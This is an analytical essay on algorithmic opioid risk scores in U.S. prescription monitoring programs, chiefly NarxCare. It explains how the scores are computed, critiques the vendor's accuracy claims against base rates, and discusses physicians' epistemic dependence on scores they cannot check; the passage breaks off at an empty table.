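# Physicians' epistemic and moral dependence on algorithmic prescription monitoring systems

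## Prescription monitoring databases and the risk scores built on them

Prescription drug monitoring programs (PDMPs) are state-run databases of the controlled drugs, such as opioid painkillers, that pharmacies in the United States dispense. Prescribers and pharmacists can check a patient's record before prescribing or dispensing a drug, and most states require one or both to do so. Since about 2010, software developers have been adding computed scores to these databases, so a physician who opens a patient's record often sees a three-digit number beside the list of past prescriptions, meant to summarise them. The physician did not calculate this score and has little chance of checking it during a consultation. Much of the dispute about these systems concerns how relying on the score affects a physician's own judgement, and whether the score can determine what the physician ought to do.

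The best-known case comes from a 2021 *WIRED* article by the journalist Maia Szalavitz. Pozzi (2023) retells it in a philosophical paper, *Automated opioid risk scores*. Kathryn, a young woman with endometriosis, had severe abdominal pain that oral opioids mostly kept under control. She went to hospital during a bad episode, and the staff gave her opioids. A couple of days later the hospital discharged her without explanation while she was still unwell, and her gynecologist stopped treating her. She had a very high risk score in the monitoring system, which she had known nothing about. Pozzi treats the flag as a mistake. We cannot tell from one patient's story how often such things happen, and Kabella, Apollonio and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Clinical Decision Support Algorithms in Pain Management 2009–2024*, call the accounts in the *WIRED* article anecdotal. The story also conflates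 the state's record of what Kathryn had received with the score a private company computed from that record.

### What the databases hold

A controlled substance is a drug that the law restricts because people can misuse it. Federal law sorts these drugs into five schedules. Schedule I drugs, such as heroin, have no accepted medical use, so the controlled substances that doctors prescribe are in Schedules II to V. Oxycodone and the stimulant dextroamphetamine are in Schedule II, benzodiazepines (sedatives such as alprazolam) are in Schedule IV, and codeine cough syrup is in Schedule V. According to the Iowa Board of Pharmacy's *2025 Annual Report* (2026), pharmacies in Iowa, a state of just over three million people, dispensed about 5.2 million prescriptions for controlled substances in 2025. The most frequently dispensed drug was dextroamphetamine rather than an opioid.

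Each time a prescription is dispensed, the database gains one entry. In California's database, which Wang, Stofer and colleagues (2026) used in *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring*, an entry gives the drug, its strength and quantity, the number of days it should last, the date, the prescriber, the pharmacy, and the patient's age, gender, ZIP code and method of payment. Each state decides what else to include. According to the Ohio Board of Pharmacy's *2024-2025 Biennial Report*, Ohio's database also covers two drugs that are not controlled (gabapentin and naltrexone) and every sale of medical marijuana, and since 2024 it has alerted clinicians to non-fatal overdoses treated in the state's emergency departments.

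Wang and colleagues point out that the databases record no diagnoses, and that they miss much of the methadone specialist clinics give out for opioid addiction because federal confidentiality rules limit what those clinics report. The databases also don't show whether the patient took the tablets or what drugs the patient bought on the street. A patient with cancer pain who sees three specialists can have much the same record as someone collecting tablets to sell.

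### From police files to the clinic

The early programs served law enforcement. California's dates to 1939, when prescribers had to use triplicate forms and one copy went to the state's narcotics bureau. The state's Department of Justice still runs the program. Pozzi dates the first electronic databases to the 1990s, while Kabella and colleagues place the general move from paper to electronic records in the 2000s. Ohio's legislature authorized its database in 2004 to deal with misuse and "diversion", the movement of prescribed drugs into illicit hands, and Iowa's went live in 2009.

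The federal HITECH Act of 2009 provided money to put this data on physicians' screens. Kabella and colleagues report that it allocated $25.9 billion to health information technology, and that in 2010 James Huizenga, an emergency physician and software developer in Ohio, devised the first algorithm to estimate from PDMP data how likely a patient was to be using prescribed drugs properly. The algorithm went to market as NarxCheck and later became NarxCare, the commercial platform at the center of most of the controversy. Its vendor, then called Appriss Health, is now Bamboo Health. From 2011 a federal project ran pilots in five states. One pilot fed PDMP data into the clinical workflow in Indianapolis, and another, in Ohio, examined how risk indicators affected prescribing.

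Opioid manufacturers also supported these systems. In 2017, Purdue Pharma, the maker of OxyContin, gave $3.1 million to connect Virginia's electronic health records to its PDMP through NarxCare. Drawing on company documents released in litigation, Kabella and colleagues argue that the industry liked such tools because they treat the opioid crisis as a problem of patient behavior rather than drug marketing. The documents they cite show funding and lobbying, but not that a manufacturer helped develop the formula for any score. The researchers acknowledge that the archive is incomplete.

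Police kept their access to prescription databases when clinicians began using them. In Ohio, the database is open to prescribers and pharmacists, but also to licensing boards looking for suspect prescribing patterns, police working on diversion cases, drug courts checking on participants, and hospital committees reviewing a colleague. Iowa's board reviews statistics on how often police and regulators use its system. It also sends reports to everyone who has prescribed a controlled drug in the previous six months (12,502 prescribers in the latest round of 2025), comparing each of them with others in the same specialty, so a physician who consults the database also appears in it. Patients have less access. They can ask the state for a copy of their prescription data, but according to Bamboo Health's *NarxCare® Frequently Asked Questions* they cannot open NarxCare itself. The company also says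 NarxCare is not intended for law enforcement, though each state decides who may see PDMP data.

### What the physician sees

Few clinicians now visit a separate website to check a prescription monitoring database. The Texas State Board of Pharmacy's *PMP Quarterly Data Report* for the first quarter of 2026 records about 84 million searches, 81 percent of them from inside an electronic health record. In Ohio, more than 95 percent of prescribers reach the database that way.

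The physician sees a page of tiles, which Bamboo Health's *NarxCare User Manual* (2024) describes individually. Some of them, including the patient's details, the table of prescriptions and the lists of prescribers and pharmacies, belong to the state's database and would be there without NarxCare. NarxCare first adds a graph that gives each prescriber a row and puts the newest prescriptions on the left. Each prescription is a colored bar, red for opioids, blue for sedatives and green for stimulants, and the color deepens where prescriptions overlap. A patient with one doctor and a steady prescription has a single tidy band, while several doctors and overlapping supplies produce a scatter of dark blocks. A busy physician would probably find this quicker to read than a table.

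Four scores appear next to the graph, each running from 000 to 999. Three are Narx Scores, for narcotics (meaning opioids), sedatives and stimulants. The first two digits of a Narx Score rank the patient's recent exposure to that class of drug against other patients in the state's database, and the last digit is the number of active prescriptions, so a narcotic score of 504 means the patient has four active opioid prescriptions. Nearly four in five patients score below 200. According to a NarxCare help page, a score of 000 can mean that the data needed to compute it were missing, so it is not necessarily reassuring. The fourth score, the Overdose Risk Score (ORS), comes from a statistical model that compares the patient's record with the records of people who died of an unintentional overdose. Roughly nine in ten patients have an ORS below 400.

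Finally there are warning indicators, which are either on or off. In Bamboo Health's *NarxCare Application Overview* (2023) the standard set has three triggers:

- more than five prescribers of controlled drugs in any 365 days;
- more than four pharmacies in any 90 days;
- an average above 40 morphine milligram equivalents over two years, together with prescriptions totaling more than 100 at some point in that time. (The unit converts different opioids to the amount of morphine with the same strength.)

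States can replace these with thresholds of their own, or add flags, for instance for a patient who holds a marijuana card.

Where a risk score appears may matter as much as its value. Bamboo Health's 2023 overview encourages clinicians to look at the Narx Scores early in the visit, and notes that many health record systems put them in the patient's header or beside the vital signs. The 2024 manual says that many systems show them on the full patient report. Iowa's board distinguishes between two calls that its software makes to the database. The first is automatic and can place a risk score directly in a patient's pharmacy record. The second happens only when somebody opens the full report. A pharmacist can therefore have the score without having looked at the prescriptions behind it. Bamboo Health's position is that nobody should work this way, and its manual repeatedly reminds users that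 NarxCare should aid medical decisions, not replace them, and that no score is sufficient reason on its own to give or withhold a drug.

Some tools similar to NarxCare use fuller medical records. Epic, whose electronic health record many American hospitals use, offers an opioid risk score computed from the data in that record. The federal Veterans Health Administration uses the Stratification Tool for Opioid Risk Mitigation (STORM) to estimate a patient's risk of an overdose or a suicide-related event.

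### How far the scores reach

Published figures for NarxCare's reach differ widely. Wang and colleagues report that it is used in over 20 states, while Kabella and colleagues report that it is used in 52 of the 54 programs run by states and territories.

The larger figure looks like a misreading. Kabella and colleagues take it from Bamboo Health's *Annual Impact Report* (2025), where 52 is the number of states and territories in the company's whole network. That network includes a referral service for addiction treatment, software for crisis lines and a system that tells doctors when their patients enter or leave hospital. The report does not mention NarxCare. In an undated FAQ, Bamboo Health says that more than 40 states and territories run their PDMP on its software and more than 20 states use NarxCare, and it warns that running the software does not imply using NarxCare. Iowa pays for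 the two products separately, at $117,820 in the 2026 contract year for the database software and $186,000 a year for NarxCare. A federal grant covered NarxCare in 2025, and the program's administrator has been looking for a way to fund it from 2026 on.

"More than 20 states" is therefore the figure to use, though the vendor gives it without naming the states. Counting states probably understates how many patients have a score that somebody looks at, since five of the six largest pharmacy retailers also use NarxCare. A state that adopts scoring may apply it to everyone. *PDMP in Practice* (Kiefer, 2026), a presentation on Alabama's program, lists overdose risk scores for all patients among the program's features.

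The same confusion appears in the philosophical literature. Pozzi at one point expands PDMP as "Prediction Drug Monitoring Programs" and describes them as machine-learning tools. The first P stands for "prescription", and a PDMP does not make predictions without added software. The slip is small, but the paper's objections are to the scores, so they don't apply to a state that keeps only the prescription records.

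Pozzi, citing the legal scholar Jennifer Oliva, also names criminal history and past sexual abuse among the factors behind a patient's score. Part of this claim had some basis in a NarxCare product sheet (2019), which listed medical claims, health records and criminal justice data as possible sources for the predictive scores. Bamboo Health now denies that NarxCare has ever contained any of these data or a patient's history of sexual assault. The sheet described what the models could include, which is not evidence that any state's scores did include it, but outsiders could reasonably have believed the company's own advertising.

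### Opioid prescribing now

Opioid prescribing has shrunk a great deal since the states built these systems. Ohio has unusually long figures:

| Ohio | 2012 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Opioid doses dispensed (tablets, capsules, patches) | 793 million | 276 million |
| Patients who received opioids | 3.05 million | 1.45 million |
| Average daily dose per prescription (mg of morphine or equivalent) | 47.9 | 32.4 |

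Even so, about one Ohioan in eight received an opioid in 2025. The crisis hit Ohio hard, so the size of its decline may not be typical. In Iowa, the number of opioid prescriptions fell from 2016 to 2020 and has hardly changed since, although each prescription tends to be smaller. Stimulant prescriptions there are rising year after year.

The Ohio figures do not isolate the effect of the database, let alone that of the scores. The Ohio Board of Pharmacy credits the state's efforts in general, which include rules that limit most opioid prescriptions for acute pain to an average of 30 milligrams of morphine or its equivalent a day. Bamboo Health acknowledged in its 2023 overview that illicit opioids, which no PDMP records, had become a much larger cause of overdose death than when it developed the ORS. The prescribed drugs used to compute the score are now less likely to be involved in the deaths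 it is meant to predict.

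## How the scores are calculated and how well they predict harm

NarxCare displays four scores. Three of them, the Narx Scores, summarize drugs the patient has already received. Only the fourth, the Overdose Risk Score (ORS), comes from a model fitted to data on deaths, so evidence for one kind of score does not support the other.

### A Narx Score, step by step

In its manual, Bamboo Health works through the narcotic score of a hypothetical patient with a heavy prescription history. The software measures five things: the number of prescribers of controlled drugs, the number of dispensing pharmacies, the total opioid dose in morphine milligram equivalents (MME), the total sedative dose in equivalents of the benzodiazepine lorazepam, and the number of days on which prescriptions from different prescribers overlapped. It measures each over the last 60 days, six months, year and two years. In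 the last 60 days, this patient had six prescribers, four pharmacies, a total opioid dose of 1,640 MME, no sedatives and 17 days of overlap.

The software then looks up each count in a reference table that converts it to a value from 0 to 99. The company builds these tables from each state's own patients, and the values correspond roughly to percentiles. Six prescribers in 60 days become 85, for instance. For each input the software averages the four periods and multiplies the average by a fixed weight:

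| | Prescribers | Pharmacies | Opioid dose | Sedative dose | Overlapping days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last 60 days | 85 | 78 | 74 | 0 | 41 |
| Last 6 months | 76 | 56 | 87 | 0 | 70 |
| Last year | 84 | 62 | 88 | 0 | 64 |
| Last 2 years | 64 | 49 | 87 | 0 | 52 |
| Average | 77 | 61 | 84 | 0 | 57 |
| Weight | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Average × weight | 77 | 61 | 252 | 0 | 114 |

The products add up to 504, and dividing by the sum of the weights, 8, gives 63. The patient has two active opioid prescriptions, so the software writes a 2 after the 63 and the physician sees 632.

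Only about 1 percent of patients have a Narx Score of 600 or more, so this patient is near the very top. Reading the 63 as a percentile would wrongly place the patient only a little above the middle. An average of percentile ranks is not itself a percentile rank, because few people rank high on every input at once and most patients' averages are therefore low.

Recent prescriptions count for more than old ones, partly because a prescription from last week falls inside all four periods. The prescriber and pharmacy tables also give the same count a lower value over a longer period. For example, four pharmacies get a value of 78 over two months but 35 over two years.

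The two dose inputs carry half the total weight, and prescribers, pharmacies and overlaps carry the other half. A patient who takes a high dose from one doctor can therefore get the same mid-range score as a patient who takes small doses from many. The company acknowledges this and tells clinicians to check the prescriptions to tell the two apart. One of its examples is a man with back pain, a narcotic score of 671 and 17 prescribers in a year. He may attend a clinic where he sees whoever is on duty, or have no regular doctor and rely on urgent care. Overlapping prescriptions count only if they come from different prescribers, so seeing several doctors can raise the score through both the prescriber and overlap inputs.

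A patient who has never received an opioid can still have a narcotic score, because the sedative dose is one of the inputs. Bamboo Health's 2023 overview describes a 46-year-old woman with chronic anxiety who takes benzodiazepines and has no opioids on her record, but has a narcotic score of 30. The company calls this an "awareness value", meant to make physicians think before adding opioids to benzodiazepines or the reverse, because the combination can dangerously slow breathing. A physician who doesn't know that sedatives count toward the score could easily take hers as a sign of past opioid use. If the patient in the worked example also took sedatives, with an average value of 80, the score would rise from 63 to 73 with no change in opioid use. The 2024 manual omits the woman's case but keeps the sedative dose in the formula.

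An outsider could not recompute a real patient's score from the manual. Its reference tables are examples, and those for prescribers and pharmacies stop at six. The tables also disagree with the surrounding text. The table for opioid doses gives 26 for any dose of 120 or more, but one passage converts a dose of 160 over 60 days to 20, and the worked example converts 1,640 to 74.

The calculation does not include overdoses, addiction or any other harm. The company took the inputs from published research on risk factors, but it set the weights itself and did not fit them to outcomes. Its 2019 NarxCare product sheet nevertheless equated higher scores with "higher risk and misuse". The current manual calls the scores summaries of exposure, which is fairer.

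### The Overdose Risk Score

Bamboo Health based the ORS on data from more than 5,000 people in one Midwestern state who died of unintentional overdoses, confirmed by autopsy, between 2013 and 2016. It compared them with about 500,000 patients of similar age and the same gender who had received controlled drugs over the same period and had not died of an overdose.

The company fitted a logistic regression to these records. This standard statistical model multiplies each input by a coefficient, adds up the results and converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1. Fitting the model means finding the coefficients that best separate the people who died from those who did not. Because the company chose how many survivors to include for each death, the model can estimate how much a feature multiplies the odds of dying, but it cannot by itself give a patient's actual chance of dying. Neither the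 overview nor the manual gives the coefficients or the rule that turns the result into a score from 000 to 999.

They do list the inputs and their approximate weights. Version 1 has nine inputs, all based on doses, prescribers, pharmacies or high-dose prescriptions. The opioid dose over the past year has the most weight, at 25 to 30 percent. This dose includes buprenorphine and methadone dispensed to treat opioid addiction, so a patient's score can rise when they start treatment. The company warns clinicians to watch for this.

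Bamboo Health's *NarxCare & the Overdose Risk Score* (2023), a set of slides, presents version 2 as a response to the changing epidemic and to deaths from fentanyl, with "a different approach" to addiction treatment. Bamboo Health's 2024 manual lists the ten inputs. A history of medication for opioid addiction is now the heaviest, at about 30 percent, followed by "high-risk" prescriptions in the past year (19 percent), male gender (16 percent), the number of pharmacies (10 percent) and age (up to 6 percent). The number of prescribers is no longer an input. Buprenorphine also counts as a high-risk prescription, so a patient who takes it for addiction scores on both of the heaviest inputs. The score will therefore be high for patients who are doing what their doctors would want, though there is a case for this, since people in treatment have an addiction and addiction is dangerous.

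Age and gender alone can produce a substantial score. The manual describes a 56-year-old man whose only controlled prescription in the past year was for testosterone, and it attributes his ORS of 320 entirely to his age and gender. It's hard to see how the company could have derived these weights from the sample the manual describes. If it matched the survivors to the dead by age and gender, the two groups should hardly differ in either, and a regression could not estimate how much each contributes to risk. The manual doesn't explain this, but perhaps the matching was looser than it sounds, or the company took the weights from another source.

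Neither version includes mental illness, lung disease or a previous overdose, which are obvious warning signs. The Ohio Board of Pharmacy's database alerts clinicians to non-fatal overdoses, but the board confirms that these do not affect the patient's ORS.

Bamboo Health has also changed how it describes the score's purpose. In 2023 it called the ORS an indicator of the likelihood of an unintentional overdose death. Its FAQ now says the score "does not predict" whether a patient will have one. The distinction has some bearing on whether regulators treat the software as a medical device. Yet the company's 2024 manual still reports the score's precision and recall, which measure how well a score predicts outcomes.

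### What a precision of 75 percent means

Measuring a score's accuracy requires choosing a cut-off and treating everyone above it as flagged. Sensitivity, or recall, is the share flagged among people who died. Specificity is the share not flagged among survivors. Positive predictive value, or precision, is the share of flagged people who died. For version 1 of the ORS, Bamboo Health reports a sensitivity of 57 percent, a specificity of 81 percent and a precision of 75 percent.

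Precision is the figure a physician would most want, because the physician starts from a high score and wonders what it means. A precision of 75 percent sounds as though three in four flagged patients will die of an overdose. They will not. Precision depends on how common the event is among the people tested:

precision = (sensitivity × share who die) ÷ [sensitivity × share who die + (1 − specificity) × share who survive]

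Suppose that half the people in a sample died. Of every 100 deaths the score flags 57, and of every 100 survivors it wrongly flags 19. That makes 57 deaths among 76 flagged people, which is exactly 75 percent. The published figure therefore describes a sample in which half the people died, although the company's training sample had only about one death for every hundred survivors. With the same sensitivity and specificity, precision collapses as deaths become rarer:

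| Share of patients who die | Deaths per 100,000 patients | Deaths flagged | Survivors flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50,000 | 28,500 | 9,500 | 75% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 570 | 18,810 | about 3% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 57 | 18,981 | about 0.3% |

Bamboo Health does not publish the figures for 1 and 0.1 percent, but they can be calculated from its own sensitivity and specificity values. Its table of deaths by score also shows that most people with high scores had not died. Among the 75,898 people in the training sample who scored 300 or more, 2,470 had died, or about 3 percent. Even in the highest band, 800 and above, 32 of 224 had died, or about 14 percent.

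Real patients die of overdoses less often than people in that sample did. *A call for better validation of opioid overdose risk algorithms* (McElfresh, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports 106,699 overdose deaths in the United States in 2021, or roughly one per 3,000 residents. People who receive controlled drugs presumably die of overdoses at a higher rate, but that rate is probably closer to 0.1 percent a year than to 1 percent.

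A score with low precision can still be useful. If a flag leads a physician to offer naloxone, a drug that reverses opioid overdoses, then making several hundred offers for each death correctly predicted may be reasonable. But if it leads the physician to refuse pain treatment, several hundred patients are denied it for each correct prediction, and the refusal may not prevent the death.

The company does not state the cut-off behind its figures, but the score bands allow an estimate. In the training sample, a cut-off of 200 would flag 79 percent of the people who died and leave 37 percent of the survivors unflagged. With a cut-off of 300, those figures would be 47 percent and 86 percent. The company's figures fall between these, so its cut-off was probably in the 200s.

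### The company's test in another state

Models usually do worse on new data than on the data used to fit them, so a test on other patients is more informative. Bamboo Health ran one with about 400 deaths and 32,000 survivors from a different state, between 2017 and 2023. Version 1 flagged 63 percent of the patients who died (its sensitivity) and 59 percent of those who survived (a specificity of 41 percent). Flagging 59 percent of patients at random would have done almost as well. If 1 percent of patients died, the precision would again be about 1 percent.

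The results look slightly better when broken down by score. People who scored 500 or more made up about 9 percent of the deaths and 2.5 percent of the survivors, so a very high score had some predictive value. But more than half of the people who died had scored below 200. The published figures also imply a cut-off below 200, lower than the one for the training sample, and the company doesn't explain the change.

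Bamboo Health offers two explanations for the weaker result, the shift to illicit opioids and the spread of addiction treatment. Of the people who died in the later sample, 23 percent had received medication for addiction, compared with 7 percent in the training sample, and the doses raised their scores. Both explanations are plausible, and both apply to current patients wherever version 1 is still used.

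Version 2's reported results are much better. Its sensitivity is 71 percent and its specificity 79 percent on the training sample, and 75 and 73 percent in the other state. Its precision is 77 and 73 percent, but these figures again come from samples in which half the people died. If 1 percent had died, precision would be about 3 percent in both.

The tables by score band are less encouraging. They give odds ratios, which compare the odds of death in each band with the odds among people who scored below 200:

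| Score | Version 1, training state | Version 1, other state | Version 2, training state | Version 2, other state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200–299 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| 300–399 | 3.4 | 1.6 | 14.3 | 3.8 |
| 400–499 | 7.5 | 1.6 | 64.3 | 4.7 |
| 500–599 | 12.4 | 4.4 | 182.4 | 4.8 (all scores from 500) |

In the training state, risk appears to rise steeply with the version 2 score, reaching an odds ratio of 841 for scores of 800 and above. In the other state, about 4 in every 1,000 people who scored below 200 had died, compared with 14 in the 200s, 14 in the 300s, and 17 from 400 up. Version 2 may therefore be able to identify a group at unusually low risk, but in that test, risk differed little among people who scored 200 or more. The sample was small and the company rounded its numbers, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but a gradient similar to the one in the training state would have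 been hard to miss.

The published accuracy figures also contain a discrepancy. In the other state, 300 of the 400 people who died had scores of 300 or more, which matches the reported sensitivity of 75 percent. But only about 36 percent of the survivors scored below 300, while the company reports a specificity of 73 percent. The reported sensitivity and specificity could both be right only if, among people with scores in the 300s, nearly all those who died scored higher than nearly all those who survived. If the table is correct, 1.5 percent of people who scored 300 or more had died, compared with 1.3 percent of everyone in the sample.

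The company built version 2 using deaths from the same years as version 1, 2013 to 2016. It began work on version 2 in 2021, with fentanyl in mind, but the tables for both versions add up to the same 5,247 deaths and 525,247 survivors.

An older tutorial on the Texas system, *Overdose Risk Score*, describes a model built on Ohio's 2014 overdose deaths, in which risk doubles about every 100 points. Patients scoring above 900 are more than 300 times as likely to die as those scoring below 200, whereas the highest odds ratio in the 2023 overview is 29.

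### An attempt to rebuild the model

Outside researchers cannot test the ORS directly without its coefficients, but they can train their own models using the published list of inputs. Wang and colleagues did this for version 1, using California's prescription database and a national set of insurance claims. They tried logistic regression, decision-tree methods and neural networks, and added information on income, education and disability in each patient's neighborhood. Their models' precision ranged from 0.01 to 0.32, compared with the company's figure of 0.75.

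They suggest that Bamboo Health may have used undisclosed inputs or data processing, or that information about the deaths leaked into the inputs. Either is possible, but most of the gap would exist even if the company's sensitivity and specificity were exactly right. About 1 percent of the California patients and about one in nine of the insured patients had the outcome being predicted. At those rates, a sensitivity of 57 percent and a specificity of 81 percent would give precisions of about 3 and 27 percent, well within the range the researchers found. Their comparison mainly shows that the figure of 0.75 is misleading, rather than that the model behind it is flawed.

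The reconstruction has other limits, several of which the researchers acknowledge. They could not test predictions of overdose deaths with either data set. In the California data, they used the start of medication for opioid addiction as a stand-in for addiction, which misses people who never get treatment and much of the methadone that specialist clinics supply. In the claims data, they used diagnosis codes for opioid-related harm. The claims do not identify pharmacies, so the models built on them lacked the input with the second-largest weight in version 1, and the researchers' list of inputs does not include sedative doses either. Nobody appears to have published a similar reconstruction of version 2.

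One of their results does carry over, namely that more elaborate methods and extra data on neighborhoods did not make the models perform well. The problem may therefore lie more in what prescription records contain than in the choice of formula. An earlier review, *Assessing opioid overdose risk* (Tseregounis and Henry, 2021), gives this some support. It compared twelve prediction models by their c-statistic, the probability that a randomly chosen patient who had the event scored higher than a randomly chosen patient who did not. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Models that included clinical information, such as diagnoses, ranged from 0.75 to 0.95, and models without it from 0.69 to 0.82. All twelve used data from 2016 or earlier, only two had been tested on patients from a different setting, and they shared a high rate of false alarms, largely because overdoses are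 rare.

### Does a full medical record help?

Epic's opioid risk score uses the patient's medical record, which contains more kinds of information than a prescription database. It estimates the risk that a patient will overdose or be diagnosed with opioid use disorder within a year. In *External validation of Epic’s risk of opioid abuse and overdose model*, Hooker, Rossom and colleagues (2026) tested it on 704,764 primary care patients in three health systems, none of whom had such a diagnosis at the start. Over the next 12 months, 2,362 of them (0.3 percent) overdosed or received the diagnosis.

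The score ranked patients well, with a c-statistic of 0.815, but it classed as high risk only 185 of the 2,362 patients who had an event, a sensitivity of 8 percent. It also gave that label to about 2,480 patients who had no event, so its precision was about 7 percent.

These results are compatible because how well a score ranks patients is separate from where its cut-off is set. Epic's cut-off is so strict that only 0.4 percent of patients cross it. Those patients are about 20 times as likely as the average patient to have an event, but most events happen among the many patients below the cut-off. A lower cut-off would catch more events but raise more false alarms. Hooker and colleagues also found the score poorly calibrated, meaning that the risks it gave did not match how often events occurred. It underestimated the risk for patients who went on to have an event.

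In an interview for Filter's *Primary Care “Opioid Risk Scores” Poorly Predict Individual OD Risk*, Hooker worried more about missed patients than about false alarms. She also objected that because the model predicts new diagnoses of opioid use disorder along with overdoses, it leaves out everyone who already has the disorder, for whom an overdose warning could matter a great deal. Another researcher told Filter that Epic had trained the model on data from 2015 to 2018, before much of the change in the drug supply. Epic did not comment in time for publication. The comparison with NarxCare is inexact because Epic's score predicts a broader event and the researchers followed ordinary primary care patients, but Epic's richer data did not remove the difficulty of predicting a rare event.

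### The narcotic score as a first screen

The best independent evidence for NarxCare concerns its narcotic Narx Score. In *Validation and Threshold Identification of a Prescription Drug Monitoring Program*, Cochran, Brown and colleagues (2021) recruited adults who were picking up opioids at 19 pharmacies of a national chain. They compared each person's score with the results of a World Health Organization questionnaire on alcohol, smoking and drug use, and used machine learning to find the best thresholds for sorting people by risk. A summary in the CTN Library, which collects work from a federal network that runs addiction treatment trials, calls the score's accuracy "fair" and concludes that it could serve as a universal screener in community pharmacies.

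Bamboo Health's *Peer-Reviewed Study Supports NarxCare as Effective Patient Screening Solution for Opioid Risk* (2024) presents this evidence somewhat more favorably. It reports 1,523 participants in Ohio and Indiana and quotes Cochran, the lead researcher, calling the score a useful screening tool for prescribers. The research, which was paid for by the federal government and not the company, does support using the score for screening. That is a modest use, since screening only picks out people for a closer look, and the company itself says that the thresholds should prompt a review of the prescription history. Because the study measured the score and the questionnaire at one visit, it can show whether people with high scores report risky use now, but not who will overdose later. It also did not test the ORS.

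Other research has tested the ORS against outcomes very different from overdose. *Preoperative NarxCare overdose risk scores greater than 100*, a 2026 study, links higher scores to less improvement and more dissatisfaction after hip replacement. This finding may help surgeons, but it doesn't show whether the score identifies people who will die. The study also treats a score of 0 as meaning that the patient has never taken prescription drugs, though 000 can mean that data are missing.

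### Whether the scores help patients

Physicians need to know both whether such a tool predicts what it should and whether using it helps patients. McElfresh and colleagues call checking the first technical validation and checking the second clinical validation. In 2023 they found three public studies of the ORS, with patients from Ohio, Indiana and Michigan only. (They appear to count the pharmacy study among these, although it tested the narcotic score.) The scores were somewhat predictive, and performed about as well as simpler "red flag" rules. McElfresh and colleagues found no analysis of how the ORS performs for different groups of patients, and no clinical evaluation of it.

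A clinical evaluation of the ORS would need an agreed purpose to measure it against. The same researchers found that marketing material presented the score as a way to raise awareness, while user guides recommended particular actions for particular score ranges. One older guidance sheet, *Explain the Overdose Risk Score*, advises clinicians to consider admitting or referring a patient who shows evidence of a substance use disorder. The company responds to the criticism that NarxCare is a "black box" by saying that it gives clients comprehensive information, including the inputs and their weights. This is partly true, and the company discloses more than many vendors do, but a physician who has read all of the information still cannot calculate a patient's ORS by hand or learn how often people with that score, in that state and year, die.

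The Veterans Health Administration has gone further in testing its own tool, STORM. McElfresh and colleagues report that its developers tested the model on more than 1.1 million patients, nearly everyone in the system who had received an opioid in 2010, and that randomized evaluations then measured its effects on patients and on clinicians' work. The tests also showed that the model predicts less well for veterans who are older, female or not white. Elizabeth Oliva, one of the researchers making this comparison, helped develop STORM, so the group is not disinterested, but the difference in published testing is clear.

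*Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)*, the 2026 protocol for a trial planned in and around Pennsylvania, describes a model that uses medical records to estimate the risk of an overdose in the next three months. The researchers will randomly assign whole primary care practices to one of three arms. They first ran the model silently for four months to check its calibration and fairness on current patients.

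## Epistemic dependence: relying on a score one cannot check

Physicians regularly act on information they cannot check themselves, such as a pathologist's reading of a biopsy, and few people object. Why should a risk score be different? In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig gave a definition that later writers on computer systems adopted. Person B is epistemically dependent on person A when A has evidence for a claim and B has none, but B has good reasons to believe that A does. B then has good reason to accept the claim but no way of assessing it. B may lack the training to do A's research or to judge it, and may not even understand the evidence.

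Hardwig thinks B's belief can still be rational. If only people who had the evidence could believe rationally, then most of what anyone believes about medicine or physics would be irrational, and the more a society found out, the less rational its members would become. Thinking for oneself about everything would produce cruder and less reliable beliefs than asking people who know. Experts depend on each other too. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in it.

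Such deference has limits. B's reasons concern A's competence rather than the claim itself, so a chain of people relying on each other must end with someone who has the evidence. B may also refuse to defer if A has an interest in the answer, is acting in bad faith or is covering for colleagues. Hardwig notes that such suspicions matter more to a layperson than to a fellow expert, who can test the argument directly.

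To depend on the ORS in Hardwig's sense, a physician needs good reasons to believe that someone has evidence that people with high scores are in danger. Software has no reasons of its own, so that person must be one of Bamboo Health's analysts or someone who has tested their model. The published accuracy figures give a physician little reason to believe that anyone has such evidence, and the company has a commercial interest in the score. A physician who treats the ORS as a forecast anyway relies on it without the good reasons that would make the reliance rational.

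### Use, trust and automation bias

A physician can use a score without depending on it. One who sees a high Narx Score, opens the list of prescriptions and decides from the list has used the score as a prompt and could have managed without it. People also rely on calculators without much worry. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), a paper on AI systems that display their reasoning, explains that this is legitimate because people understand well enough what a calculator can and cannot do. Few physicians understand the ORS that well.

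A physician can depend on a source without trusting it. Rooksby (2009), in *How to be a responsible slave*, uses the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen's distinction between believing a claim, which means feeling that it is true, and accepting it, which means deciding to reason and act as if it were true. In Rooksby's example, an air traffic controller has seen a plane heading for a runway that the computer lists as clear. The controller may still believe the runway is occupied but act on the computer's information because the computer is usually right. Similarly, a physician could doubt that a patient is in danger and still act on a high score.

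Automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output without adequate checking, is a fault in how someone handles information, but a physician can be dependent without being at fault. Even one who reads everything on the screen carefully cannot work out the patient's ORS. A physician who ignores the table of prescriptions beside the score, however, may be biased about something that was easy to check.

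### The record and the score

Physicians depend on a prescription monitoring system for two things. The first is the record of what pharmacies have dispensed. Physicians cannot reliably get this information by interviewing patients, who forget drug names, confuse dates and sometimes conceal a prescription. The second is the score, which is an interpretation of that record.

A physician can check the record in several ways. Bamboo Health's manual describes a table of individual prescriptions, with the name, address and federal registration number of each prescriber and pharmacy. A physician who finds an entry odd can ask the patient about it or call the pharmacy. The software assembles the history by linking records that appear to belong to one person, and the physician can open the linked records to look for signs that they include someone else's prescriptions. According to Bamboo Health,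 the patient or physician can ask the state's administrator to correct an error in the record. The company describes no such remedy for a misleading score that the software has computed correctly from a correct record.

Computation alone doesn't put a number beyond checking. The manual gives this formula for the daily opioid dose in morphine milligram equivalents:

daily dose = conversion factor × tablet strength × number of tablets ÷ days' supply

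With the usual conversion factor of 1.5, a prescription for 90 oxycodone tablets of 10 milligrams, meant to last 30 days, gives a daily dose of 1.5 × 10 × 90 ÷ 30, or 45 morphine milligram equivalents. Anyone can repeat this calculation. According to the manual, abrupt changes in the dose graph may come from overlapping prescriptions. A patient who collects a refill a few days early may therefore seem to have doubled the dose, but a physician who knows the formula can spot this.

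| | What a physician can check | What stays out of reach |
|---|---|---|
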